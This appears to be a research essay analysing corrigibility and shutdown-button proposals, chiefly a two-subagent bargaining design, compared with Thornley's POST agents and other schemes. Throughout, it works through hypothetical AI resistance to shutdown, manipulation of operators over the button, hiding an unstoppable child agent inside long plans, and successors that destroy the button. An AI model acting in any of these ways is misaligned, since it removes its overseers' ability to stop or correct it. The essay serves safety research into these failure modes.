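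Suppose the subagents can do the same on the original construction site. The continuation subagent insists on a 15% chance of the child agent, which is worth 6.6 to it and 0.2 to the shutdown subagent. The shutdown subagent insists on plain work, which is worth 6 to the continuation subagent and 2 to itself. If neither gives in, the AI waits and both get 0.

If the continuation subagent holds out, it gains 0.6 if the other gives in and loses 6 if it doesn't, so it should hold out only if it thinks the other is more than 91% likely to give in. The shutdown subagent would gain 1.8 or lose 0.2, so it needs only a 10% chance. Threats therefore favour the shutdown subagent here, whatever power the programmers meant it to have. That's good for safety, but it happens only because of these particular scores. If the child agent were worth 100 units of u1 instead of 10, the continuation subagent would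 need only a 30% chance.

The commenter also mentioned commitment races. Each subagent does best if it commits first, because the other must then accept its terms or get the default. Both therefore have a reason to commit as early as possible, even before working out what the other is likely to do. If they commit to incompatible demands, the AI is stuck with its default action. If that action is safe, the only harm is that the programmers have an AI that doesn't work.

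The commenter sketched three repairs and wasn't satisfied with any of them.

The first option is to measure a subagent's power by how much computing power it can use. The commenter expected this to make everything more chaotic, and the measure doesn't fit Wentworth and Lorell's assumption that both subagents are idealised reasoners.

The second is a veto that sometimes fails. The commenter thought that this would probably break the proposal without removing the threats, and the construction site example suggests the same. Suppose the shutdown subagent's veto fails 10% of the time. If the talks collapse, the continuation subagent can propose the child agent anyway, in case the veto fails. On average this gives the continuation subagent 1 unit and the shutdown subagent -1, so the shutdown subagent will now settle for anything above -1. It will accept up to a one in four chance that the child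 agent is created, compared with one in six when the veto always works. If the veto fails half the time, the limit rises to seven in twelve.

The third repair is to set each subagent's beliefs about how the others will respond so that risky threats never look worthwhile. A subagent with more optimistic beliefs would get more control, and a pessimistic one would save its veto for extreme cases such as a dangerous successor. The commenter worried that the effects would be fiddly to work out. The AI might also apply these beliefs to outside systems that resemble its subagents but behave differently. This repair seems the most similar to the rest of the design, which already makes the subagents plan around assumptions their evidence doesn't support.

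### When one subagent is cleverer than the other

On the construction site, only the continuation subagent has much reason to disable its partner, because doing so would let it escape the veto. The shutdown subagent already gets its best available score from ordinary work, so disabling its partner would only protect it from that partner's demands.

If the continuation subagent were also much more intelligent than the other subagent, it might not need to disable anything. One commenter warned that the balance might not survive such a gap. A first action can be a month of work with thousands of steps, and the more intelligent subagent could hide the child agent in one of those steps and present the whole plan as ordinary work.

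The shutdown subagent would then have to rely on its suspicions. If it thought a plan had a 10% chance of containing the child agent, it would score the plan at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × -10 = 0.8 and accept it. It would veto the plan only if it put the chance above one in six, and it would then also veto an honest plan that looked the same. A large gap in intelligence therefore means the programmers lose either safety or useful work.

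In the discussion under the proposal, Wentworth argued that limits on reasoning basically stop mattering in practice once a mind passes a certain threshold, and that even a moderately superhuman AI would be past it. In his example, an agent that knows the standard statistical description of a gas can predict the gas about as well as a computer the size of Jupiter could, because chaotic motion wipes out all the other information. Two subagents past the threshold might then be equals for practical purposes.

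The analogy is less convincing when an opponent has written the plan, because the opponent may have hidden a flaw in it, while nothing in a gas is deliberately hidden. Planting a flaw in a long program can be much easier than finding it.

Wentworth was replying to a commenter's related worry that subagents with limited time to think might make a harmful deal before either considered the button bet. They might then follow that deal until they found a better one. The commenter suggested giving the AI a hint, perhaps just a question in English about whether it had considered betting everything on the button. This would be easy to try, but it only helps with the one good deal that the programmers already know about.

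### Letting a formula decide

The programmers could avoid threats by not letting the subagents haggle. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining rule can be used either to predict what negotiators will agree on or to prescribe an agreement, as an arbitrator would. To prescribe one, the AI would calculate each subagent's score for every plan, apply a formula that includes bargaining power as a number, and carry out the resulting plan.

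This only works if the subagents give honest scores. Kıbrıs gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff under a fixed rule, and each does best by pretending to be less risk-averse than it is. The subagents couldn't lie about u1 and u2, since the programmers have both functions, but they could lie about their predictions. For example, the continuation subagent could report that the child agent will probably stop when asked.

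The best-known rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, which assumes two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. Each one's utility is set so that failing to cooperate is worth 0. Nash then showed that only one rule meets a short list of conditions, which in Kıbrıs's version are:

- The agreement is Pareto-optimal.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get equal amounts.
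- Changing the scale of either side's utility makes no difference.
- Removing options that the two sides wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

The rule chooses the agreement with the highest product of the two subagents' utilities. If the programmers drop the second condition, they can raise each utility to an exponent before multiplying. The exponents add up to 1, and a higher exponent gives a subagent more bargaining power.

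The fourth condition is controversial. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of conditions that lead to a different rule. Their rule finds the most each side could get from any plan that both accept, then gives each side the same fraction of its own maximum, with that fraction as large as possible. If new options improve one side's prospects and leave the other side's maximum unchanged, the first side never ends up worse off. Nash's rule doesn't guarantee this.

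All of these rules allow agreements that depend on chance, so they apply directly to the gamble on the construction site. If the AI builds the child agent with probability p and otherwise does plain work, the scores are

- u1 = 6 + 4p for the continuation subagent, and
- u2 = 2 - 12p for the shutdown subagent.

The veto allows any p up to 1/6, where u2 reaches 0. The rules choose the following:

| Rule | Chance of building the child agent | u1 | u2 |
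|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal power | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/66 (1.5%) | 6.06 | 1.82 |
| Nash, continuation subagent has 0.9 of the power | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Nash, continuation subagent has 0.95 | 1/12 (8.3%) | 6.33 | 1 |
| Nash, continuation subagent has 0.99 | 3/20 (15%) | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| Nash, continuation subagent has all of it | 1/6 (16.7%) | 6.67 | 0 |

With equal power, Nash's rule rejects the gamble because the shutdown subagent would lose a large part of its small gain, while the continuation subagent would add only a little to its large one. The rule gives the continuation subagent a chance of the child agent only if its power, a, is above 0.9. That chance is then p = (10a - 9)/6.

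Taylor's single agent, which maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, switched to the child agent at a weight of 0.75. This is equivalent to the subagents' threshold, where their powers are 0.9 and 0.1, because Nash's rule in effect divides each side's power by what that side is already getting. At plain work this gives 0.9/6 = 0.15 and 0.1/2 = 0.05, the same ratio as 0.75 to 0.25. Above the threshold, Taylor's agent builds the child agent for certain, while the two subagents build it with a probability that rises slowly to a maximum of 1/6.

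The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule allows a small chance of the child agent even though it doesn't favour either side. Plain work gives the shutdown subagent 100% of its maximum of 2 but gives the continuation subagent only 90% of its maximum of 6.67. The rule moves both to 91%. In effect, the continuation subagent gets more because of an option that nobody wants it to have. Under Nash's rule with equal power, the outcome here would be the same whether or not the child agent could be built, so the condition that Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected looks like an advantage for this purpose.

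This makes giving the continuation subagent most of the power look risky, though not hopeless. In the example, a share of 0.9 is already most of the power and does no harm. A higher share wouldn't produce more useful work, because plain work is already the best safe option for both subagents, and it would add a chance of building the child agent. The trade-off would be harder on a site where some ordinary investments lower u2, because the continuation subagent would then need power to get them approved.

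The safe range also depends on the scores, so no fixed share of power is safe for every plan an AI might think of. If the child agent scored -1,000 on u2 instead of -10, the threshold would rise from 0.9 to about 0.9987. But if the child agent were worth more than 42 units of u1, it would have some chance of being built even with equal power. At 1,000 units, that chance would be about 8%. An AI might well find plans that beat plain work by such a margin, since a child agent that nobody can stop could keep building for a very long time.

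A simpler response is to forbid gambles. Removing the AI's random number generator wouldn't be enough, because the subagents could tie their agreement to any event they can't predict. Kıbrıs makes the same point about a couple who can't agree on how to spend Sunday and let the weather decide. The programmers could instead have the AI enforce only contracts that depend on the button. The shutdown subagent could then veto the child agent after losing a gamble, which would make the gamble worthless.

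Even so, the subagents could reach a similar result without randomizing. They could remove the stop function from some machines and leave it on the rest, and the shutdown subagent would accept this as long as the total loss on u2 stayed within its budget.

### A.H.'s attempt with Nash bargaining

A.H.'s agent uses a product rule without the do-operators. It obeys when someone presses its shutdown button, but it still has a reason to manipulate the button. The agent maximises the product of an ordinary-task utility and a shutdown utility, both between 0 and 1. If nobody presses the button, the shutdown utility takes a fixed value that A.H. does not specify.

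The agent faces the same three-way dilemma as the switching agent. If it values a press more or less than no press, it will give up some of the ordinary task to change the odds of a press. The two values will rarely be equal unless the programmers adjust them, which leads back to utility indifference and its problems.

Multiplying the utilities does weaken the incentive to manipulate. The switching agent loses utility by neglecting the ordinary task only if the button stays unpressed. A.H.'s agent loses utility either way, because the ordinary-task utility is part of the product in both cases. A.H. shows that this isn't enough to prevent manipulation, since a large enough change in the chance of a press still outweighs a small enough loss.

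Wentworth attributed the failure to the missing do-operators. A second difference, which neither Wentworth nor A.H. discusses, is that A.H.'s agent maximises the average of a product, while Nash's rule maximises the product of two averages. Nash assigns utilities to "anticipations", which include uncertain prospects such as an even chance of a Buick or a Cadillac, so each person's utility is already an average before the rule multiplies the two together.

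The two formulas can value the same bargain very differently. Suppose a coin toss decides which side gets everything, worth 1, and which gets nothing, worth 0. One side always gets 0, so the product is always 0, and so is its average. Each side's average is 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Nash explicitly allows for a fair bargain that lets chance decide who gains, but A.H.'s formula gives such a bargain no value. The button bet has the same form, with the button in place of the coin.

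We can use invented numbers to test whether the second difference makes the bargain stable. The ordinary task is worth 0.8 if the button stays unpressed and 0.4 if the agent shuts down after a press. A successful shutdown is worth 1. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the operators alone, 10% if it persuades them not to press, and 90% if it alarms them. Either kind of manipulation reduces the ordinary task's value by a tenth. The best choice in each row is in bold.

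| What the agent maximises | Shutdown utility if unpressed | Leave them alone | Persuade | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the product (A.H.) | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.10 | **0.33** |
| | 0.5 | **0.40** | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| | 0.8 | 0.52 | **0.55** | 0.38 |
| Product of the averages (Nash) | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | **0.36** |
| | 0.5 | **0.45** | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| | 0.8 | 0.54 | **0.56** | 0.39 |
| Product of the averages, with do-operators | Any value | **0.80** | 0.72 | 0.72 |

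Using Nash's actual rule changes the numbers but not the choices. Only the do-operators in the last row remove the manipulation, so Wentworth's diagnosis was right. With them, the continuation subagent counts the 0.8 for an unpressed button and the shutdown subagent counts the 1 for a successful shutdown, and the chance of a press doesn't affect either value.

If the programmers leave out the do-operators, the correction removes the reason A.H.'s agent obeys a press, which is that ignoring it makes the product 0. Under Nash's rule, ignoring a press doesn't make the average shutdown utility 0, because that average also includes the cases where nobody presses the button.

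Suppose that on the shutdown goal, an unpressed button scores 1, a successful shutdown scores 0.5, and ignoring a press scores 0. Suppose also that shutting down lowers the score on the ordinary task from 0.8 to 0.1. If a press is as likely as not, a policy of obeying the button averages 0.45 on the task and 0.75 on shutdown, for a product of 0.34. A policy of ignoring it averages 0.8 and 0.5, for a product of 0.40. If the two subagents sign a binding contract before the press, they will agree to ignore the button. With do-operators they wouldn't, because the continuation subagent gives no weight to what happens after a press and would have no reason to offer anything in exchange for disobedience.

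A.H. wondered whether another rule, such as Kalai-Smorodinsky, might succeed where Nash's had failed. Kalai-Smorodinsky fails in this example too. When an unpressed button is worth 0.1 and plans that ignore the button are also available, an agent following the rule alarms the operators about 22% of the time.

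## What changes when the button can be pressed at any time?

In the toy problem, the operators get one chance to press the button. A real AI might run for months, and the operators could press the button at any moment. Carey and Everitt also study a single shutdown instruction. They defend it as a snapshot of the longer problem, in which the AI can shut down at each moment. Once it has shut down, it's unlikely to resist further corrections.

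Wentworth and Lorell briefly sketch a version for many time steps. It has one subagent for each time T at which someone could first press the button, plus one for the case where nobody ever does:

- The continuation subagent maximises E[u1 | do(unpressed at every step), observations].
- For each T, a shutdown subagent maximises E[u2 | do(unpressed before T, pressed at T), observations].

They expect their earlier arguments to carry over to this version, along with the shortcomings.

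Suppose the operators of the construction site can press the button at the end of Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. The AI then has four subagents, and each of them bets all its later control on the button, as in the original design.

| Day | Subagents with a say in the day's work | If someone presses the button that evening | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, continuation | The Monday subagent takes over | The Monday subagent drops out |
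| Tuesday | Tuesday, Wednesday, continuation | The Tuesday subagent takes over | The Tuesday subagent drops out |
| Wednesday | Wednesday, continuation | The Wednesday subagent takes over | The continuation subagent takes over |

Any shutdown subagent that takes over maximises u2, so the AI shuts down. By Wednesday only two subagents are left, and they face the original toy problem.

The balance between the two goals also shifts as time passes. Critch and Russell's weights work the same way with four parties as with two. If the continuation subagent starts with a weight of 0.7 and the others with 0.1 each, its share of the total weight rises from 70% on Monday to 78% on Tuesday and 88% on Wednesday, only because the others drop out one by one.

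### Settling everything on the first day

A commenter on the 2024 proposal described how an AI with only two subagents could fail over many steps. The subagents might agree to build a successor that serves one of them forever, with the choice depending on whether someone presses the button in the first round. Each is sure it will win, so neither has a reason to negotiate further. In reality, the operators will almost certainly not press the button in the first round, because the AI has had no time to do anything worrying. The successor would then maximise u1 forever. Since u1 doesn't depend on the button, the successor would eventually destroy the button.

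The commenter added that the subagents could equally well agree to check the button in every round, but that nothing in their objectives would make them prefer that contract.

The reply was that the two-subagent version has only one point at which the button can be pressed, and that the goal was to handle that one. This is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the version with many subagents has the same problem.

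Having a separate subagent for each day seems to prevent a contract that would make later button presses ineffective. Suppose someone proposes a contract under which Monday's button settles control for good. The Monday subagent and the continuation subagent would both accept. The Tuesday subagent expects nobody to press on Monday, so it expects the contract to produce a successor that ignores Tuesday's press. It would veto the contract, and so would the Wednesday subagent.

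That protection covers only the press times that have a subagent. If the last subagent represents a press on Wednesday, none would object to a successor that obeys the button until Wednesday night and then ignores it. Wentworth and Lorell include a subagent for every possible time, but if programmers shortened the list to save computing power, the AI would have no reason to obey after the last time on it.

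### Too many vetoes

Each extra subagent can also veto plans. Another commenter argued that even if each subagent were unlikely to veto a plan, at least one almost certainly would. If each of 100 subagents independently vetoes 1% of plans, they block 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 subagents, about one plan in 23,000 gets through.

A capable planner could perhaps search through 23,000 plans to find an acceptable one. Real vetoes also wouldn't be independent. Someone replied that shorter time steps make the subagents more alike at the same rate as they make them more numerous. The subagent for a press at noon has almost the same preferences as the subagent for a press one second later. If each subagent vetoes 1% of plans, 100 independent subagents block about 63% of plans, but 100 subagents in ten independent groups whose members always agree block about 10%.

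This handles short time steps better than long runs. Suppose subagents agree if their times fall within the same hour, and different hours are independent. A day then has 24 groups, which block 21% of plans, while a month has 720, which block 99.9%.

Some vetoes are also predictable. Suppose the AI wants to assemble a crane that will be half-finished on Monday evening and will make the site safer from Tuesday on. Compared with waiting, assembling the crane scores -1 on u2 if the press comes on Monday and +1 if it comes on Tuesday or Wednesday. The Monday subagent vetoes the crane, however unlikely a press on Monday is. Most large projects probably have a stage like this, and in this design, for every stage, one subagent is certain the press will come then. The AI could still add benefits to make the plan acceptable, but it would have to do so for every such subagent.

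The person who made the point about similar subagents thought that a little work would yield a continuous-time procedure that maximises an integral over all the subagents. But they suspected that the AI would no longer be guaranteed not to manipulate people, unless each subagent believed that the button could only be pressed at exactly its own time. They also worried that planning for such strange worlds would lead to strange behaviour.

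The do-operators in Wentworth and Lorell's version already fix the button's whole history up to the press, which seems to meet the first condition. The second worry is more serious, because the continuation subagent is no longer the only one that has to plan for operators who use bombs when the button fails. With three days, the Wednesday subagent also expects the button to do nothing on Monday and Tuesday. If an explosion scores badly on u2, the Tuesday and Wednesday subagents also have a reason to talk the operators out of wanting to stop the AI. Only the Monday subagent expects the button to work as soon as anyone could need it.

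### From a button to a full set of instructions

Wentworth and Lorell hope that the approach will extend to other ways of controlling an AI. Each possible sequence of instructions would have its own subagent, with its own utility function and do-expression. They also speculate that any agent made of parts needs something similar, since the parts must accept correction to avoid working against each other.

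The many-vetoes objection was mainly to this wider hope. The commenter who raised it thought the design plausibly solved the shutdown problem, and could accept the reply about continuous time. But people might also ask an AI for a fusion power plant, a chocolate cake or a company that sells pottery, and the number of subagents would then grow exponentially.

With ten possible instructions a day, there are 100 possible sequences over two days and a million over six. A shutdown button avoids this growth because only the first press matters, so the design needs 31 subagents for 30 days. If the operators could also switch the AI back on, so that every day's button state mattered, it would need more than a billion.

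Similarity between subagents helps less here. Two sequences that differ only on the last day might call for much the same work on the first day, but a subagent certain that the operators want a cake has little in common with one certain that they want a power plant. If a million subagents each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, no search would find a plan they all accepted.

### Thornley's alternative

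*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) also has the AI consider each shutdown time separately, but with a single agent and no vetoes. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can prefer one three-day trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a three-day trajectory and a four-day one.

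A commenter asked how the two proposals relate, and Wentworth said he didn't know. Thornley's work had got him thinking about subagents, but he had never understood its properties well enough to compare the two.

A real agent can rarely choose its shutdown time outright, so it has to choose between lotteries over lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with conditions he expects competent agents to meet, implies a rule called Neutrality+. One of these conditions is that an agent with no preference among lengths won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. Similarly, if you have no preference among the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

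Neutrality+ covers any two lotteries X and Y that give a positive probability to the same finite set of lengths. The agent always chooses X if

Σ v_i(X_i) > Σ v_i(Y_i),

where the sums run over those lengths. X_i is the lottery X conditional on length i, and v_i is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. (Thornley writes u instead of v.) An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of length i given its choice, and Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out.

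In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip on resisting it:

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of a late shutdown | Expected paperclips | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 2 |

Unlike the expected-utility maximiser, the agent with Neutrality+ doesn't resist shutdown, even when it knows that resisting would work. Thornley counts this as an advantage over methods that give the agent false beliefs, since false beliefs about one subject could lead to false beliefs about others.

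The trainers can also choose how much weight to give each trajectory length. If an extra dollar in a two-day trajectory counts as much as an extra 50 cents in a three-day one, the agent acts as if the two-day trajectory were half as likely. So the rule resembles Taylor's weighted sum, with a term for every shutdown time.

Adding the terms avoids the many-vetoes problem. Thornley compares earning $1 today with earning nothing today and $3 tomorrow, when the agent might be shut down before tomorrow's work. With equal weights, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. Without vetoes, a large enough gain at one length can outweigh any loss at another.

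POST also has no shutdown goal like u2, so programmers don't have to write one, but it needs another way to deal with child agents. Thornley argues that an AI would find it easiest to copy itself, and the copies would be neutral too. Making a capable child agent that resists shutdown would probably take a separate training process, which people could watch for. This safeguard is weaker than a veto backed by a good u2, but it doesn't require a good u2.

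Both designs can produce reckless agents. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, people will almost certainly shut it down before it can earn another $100. The agent steals, because $2 beats $1 if it is shut down early and $102 beats $101 if it isn't. A continuation subagent whose u1 was the agent's bank balance would also prefer stealing, since it is sure that nobody will press the button. Thornley replies that the agent lets people shut it down and retrain it not to steal.

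Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using a reward that penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Thorstad reports that in simple grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can delay their shutdown, the trained agents chose between lengths almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed. This is evidence for the first step of Thornley's argument, the lack of a preference between lengths, but it doesn't test whether a more capable agent would go on to follow Neutrality+.

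### Conditioning on the shutdown time

In Thornley's rule, X_i is X *conditional on* length i, so the agent treats its shutdown time as evidence about the world. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents instead set the time with a do-operator. Conditioning brings back the trick from the paperclip lottery, in which an agent ties good or bad luck to the button.

Thornley illustrates this with a money-making agent and a coin toss. The agent earns $1 on each of the first two days. If the coin lands on its bad side, the agent earns nothing on the third day and shuts down on the fourth. If it lands on its good side, people will probably shut the agent down on the third day. If they don't, the agent earns another $3 before shutting down on the fourth. In advance, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the coin lands on its good side. The robot raises the chance of earning the extra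 $3 from 10% to 40%.

The first three rows of the table follow Thornley's rule with equal weights. The last three use do-operators instead, which leave the coin at 50:50.

| Agent's estimate of its earnings | Don't build the robot | Build it for free | Build it for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given shutdown on day 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Given shutdown on day 4 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| **Sum** | **4.5** | **5.33** | **3.33** |
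| Given do(shutdown on day 3) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Given do(shutdown on day 4) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| **Sum** | **5.5** | **5.5** | **3.5** |

With conditioning, the robot makes a late shutdown stronger evidence that the coin landed in the agent's favor, so the agent would pay up to about 42 cents to build it. With do-operators, the agent would pay nothing. Thornley notes that the problem can arise even for an agent that follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Such an agent doesn't treat its own choices as evidence, but the conditioning rule still makes it treat its shutdown time as evidence.

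He doesn't expect this to matter much in practice. Once the coin has landed, the agent won't spend resources to resist shutdown, so it has to bind itself beforehand, which usually takes some resources. It also won't make an extra effort to hide the robot from people who would shut it down, so they would probably notice. Binding itself may take almost no effort for an AI that can write a small program, but the point about hiding still applies.

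The same problem can occur without a robot. In another of Thornley's cases, the agent treats surviving after resisting as evidence of its own power, so it expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 from a late shutdown after resisting. Resisting therefore scores 10 under Neutrality+, while allowing shutdown still scores 4. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting, which in his example raises its chance of surviving only from 10% to 10.01%.

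A commenter on an earlier post by Thornley objected that an agent like this has to take some very implausible situations seriously, such as one where it did something terrible and people didn't shut it down. The commenter thought tricking people or hiding things from them would often look like a good option under such assumptions.

Intervening on the shutdown time leaves these situations just as strange but changes how the agent explains them. An agent that conditions on a late shutdown concludes that people probably didn't notice what it did or didn't mind, whereas an agent that uses do-operators expects people to be just as angry and the button not to respond. So giving Thornley's agent do-operators would remove its reason to build the robot, but would probably give it a reason to worry about the bombs.

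## Does the design need two subagents, and could it be built?

Thornley's proposal needs only one agent. The two subagents might also be equivalent to a single agent once they have signed their contracts. If so, programmers could perhaps build that agent directly and skip the negotiation.

### What kind of agent is the whole?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences obey a short list of axioms. One of these is independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer "A on heads, C on tails" to "B on heads, C on tails", whatever C is. So an agent that likes A and B equally can't prefer a coin toss between them to getting either for certain.

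A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that the two-subagent agent violates independence, because it should prefer a gamble on the button's state to a guaranteed press or a guaranteed non-press. Either guarantee would leave one subagent with nothing. The subagents show the same pattern when they use Nash's rule to settle who controls a single decision. As in the earlier coin-toss example, the rule assigns zero value to either subagent taking everything for certain, so the pair strictly prefers to toss a coin.

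Without binding contracts, this preference would prevent the subagents from acting. After each coin toss they would bargain again, and under Nash's rule they would agree to another toss.

Wentworth replied that the violation isn't obvious, because the subagents negotiate over many things at once. Suppose there are two decisions, and losing control of either is worth 0. Control of the first is worth 12 to the continuation subagent and 10 to the shutdown subagent, and these values are reversed for the second. Tossing a coin for each decision gives both subagents 11 on average. If each controls the decision it values more, both get 12, so the best deal involves no gamble.

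He expects the subagents to combine into some sort of expected utility maximiser if the contract argument from *Why Not Subagents?* carries over. But the "probability" this maximiser assigns to a button press would mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power rather than evidence about the operators.

An agent that maximises the weighted sum acts as if some outside force will leave the button unpressed with probability w and press it with probability 1 - w. In the construction-site example, giving the continuation subagent 0.9 of the power under Nash's rule corresponded to w = 0.75, so the AI acts as if a press were 25% likely. With equal power, w is 0.25 and the implied probability of a press rises to 75%, even if the operators hardly ever press the button. If the programmers keep the power equal but multiply every u2 score by 100, that probability drops to about 3% while the AI still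 does the same work, so it depends on their choice of units and can't be a forecast.

Both sides of this exchange seem partly right. If the subagents negotiate once over whole plans, a single w describes the result and the agent satisfies independence. If they negotiate each decision separately, w can change from one decision to the next, and the violation the commenter describes can occur.

### A single agent with a minimum score

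Another commenter asked why the AI needs subagents, since it could be a single agent whose actions have to beat the default under every objective. The commenter didn't say how the agent would choose among the acceptable actions, but in the natural version, it picks the plan with the highest E[u1 | do(unpressed)] among those that do at least as well as the default on E[u2 | do(pressed)].

On the construction site, this agent chooses plain work. If it can randomize, it builds the child agent with probability 1/6, the same probability Nash's rule gives when the continuation subagent has all the power. It makes no threats and has no partner to deceive or eliminate, and rescaling u2 still changes nothing.

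A single agent that only has to meet a minimum score on u2 loses the argument for obedience. Suppose that after the shutdown button is pressed, building at full speed scores 0 on u2, the same as the default, while shutting down scores 10. Full speed meets the minimum, so the agent has no reason to shut down. Two negotiating subagents would agree to shut down, because the shutdown subagent gains 10 units and the other loses nothing by its own estimate. The programmers can restore obedience in the single agent with an explicit rule that it maximises u2 after a press.

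The second loss is that the shutdown goal never gets more than its minimum. When the operators would certainly bomb the site if their button failed, Nash's rule with equal power chose plain work over persuading them not to press it. The single agent chooses persuasion because it scores higher on u1 and its u2 score, though half of plain work's, is still above the default's. The programmers could demand more, such as 75% of the best available gain on u2. That would rule out persuasion and cut the largest chance of building the child agent from 17% to about 4%. But they would have to choose this percentage, which is much like choosing the bargaining power.

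The agent must also judge whole plans. If it judges one action at a time, it will reject the crane that lowers u2 by 1, even when its next action would add a stop function worth 2. With that condition met, negotiation doesn't seem necessary for the toy problem. Negotiation explains why the AI would obey and gives one way to divide the gains, but programmers could write both into a single planner.

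*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces bargaining with a ranking of five objectives: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent adds them up with weights so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for violating a higher-ranked objective. This only works if the task's utility has an upper limit. In a one-round game, the AI can act without asking, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that the best policy is to wait, leave the switch working, and say only true things.

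This gives the AI a reason to maintain its switch, which the 2024 proposal doesn't attempt to do, but it requires the programmers to define every safety objective. For example, the truthfulness objective checks each statement separately, so it doesn't penalise the AI for using a one-sided selection of true facts to talk the operators out of a press.

### What the false assumption costs

Merging the subagents doesn't remove the do-operators, so the AI still plans around a button state it may have good reason to doubt. One commenter thought this broke the terms of the original problem, which they took to rule out any loss of capability, including through bad bets. The AI could also waste effort, because its continuation subagent will start month-long projects even if the operators are almost certain to stop them tomorrow, much as Holtman's factory agent improved a production line just before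 losing the use of it.

Another worry was that a subagent would have to keep reasoning after seeing something it considers impossible. Bayes' rule can't be used here, because updating on an event with probability zero would require dividing by zero. Wentworth replied that this oddity affects every agent that follows causal decision theory, since such agents plan with a model that the do-operator has altered. He thought part of the answer was that the operator belongs to the agent's planning process and isn't a belief, but he didn't claim to have the whole answer.

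The AI could keep one ordinary model of the world. Each subagent would copy it, set the button in the copy, score some plans and discard the copy. The AI would have to keep conclusions drawn in the copies from affecting the original. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that its button sensor is broken. A working sensor is right 99% of the time, and a broken one reports a press half the time, whether or not the button is pressed. If the button is equally likely to be pressed or unpressed, a reported press leaves the estimate at 2%. Under do(unpressed), the same report must be a false alarm, and the estimate rises to about 50%. If that figure carried over to the ordinary model, the AI would learn to distrust its button sensor.

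Wentworth also expects the design to inherit causal decision theory's usual failures, such as its failure in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor offers someone an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, which contains $1 million only if the predictor expected them to take the closed box alone. Someone who considers only what their choice can cause takes both boxes, since the money is already in place, and usually gets just $1,000.

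A predictor could cause trouble for this AI by running a copy of it with a simulated button. Suppose a competitor offers materials worth 3 units of u1 if the copy keeps working after a simulated press. The continuation subagent is certain that the real button will stay unpressed, but not that the simulated one will. It therefore gains from a contract under which the AI ignores presses, because the copy would follow the same contract. The case for the button bet assumed that this subagent doesn't care what happens after a press, but here it does. The shutdown subagent would still object, but the two would now have something to bargain over.

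Wentworth suggests fixing this by also intervening on every simulated instance of the button. The continuation subagent would then assume that the copy also sees an unpressed button, so it would gain nothing from instructions to disobey. But the AI would have to recognise simulated buttons inside other people's computers, and it would mispredict honest tests of whether it shuts down.

### What building it would take

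The toy problem treats the button as a labelled variable in a causal model, but a neural network that has learned to predict the world doesn't come with such labels. Its programmers would have to decide whether "the button" means a plastic disc, a voltage or a software flag, then find whatever represents it inside the network. They would also need a way to cut the button off from its causes while leaving its effects in place.

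Telling a language model to assume that nobody will press the button would be much easier, but the model might well infer from this that nothing has gone wrong. It would then be conditioning on the button not being pressed, which would bring back the trick of tying bad luck to the button.

Even a correct label could go out of date. If the network later changes how it represents its own hardware, the variable that the programmers marked may no longer track the real button. The do-operator would then fix an irrelevant variable, and the AI's planning would fully account for its ability to influence whether the button is pressed.

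One commenter also listed making an agent that doesn't override its built-in false beliefs among the main unsolved problems. Ordinary training would work against the assumption, because if presses depend on how the operators feel, a planner that exploits this will often earn more reward than one that ignores it. The programmers could make the assumption true during training by letting a random device set the button regardless of what anyone wants, which would turn Taylor's die into a training method. After training, though, presses would again depend on people, and a capable AI might notice.

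No one seems to have published an implementation of the two-subagent design, even in a toy environment. In their review of earlier work, Cullen and colleagues complain that many shutdown proposals are hard to implement or to test on current agents. They list three exceptions with experimental support, and the two-subagent design isn't one of them.

### How other designs have done in tests

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without effort or penalty, and then rewards it for not refusing. The reward for an action is the long-run value the agent predicts it would get by taking that action and refusing, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. It gains nothing by working to block a request, because its prediction already assumes that it could refuse without effort or penalty.

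This prediction resembles the continuation subagent's do(unpressed), but Hudson's agent really can refuse, so a network can learn the prediction from training runs in which the agent does. The agent probably has the same problem with bombs, since operators may try something else if it refuses.

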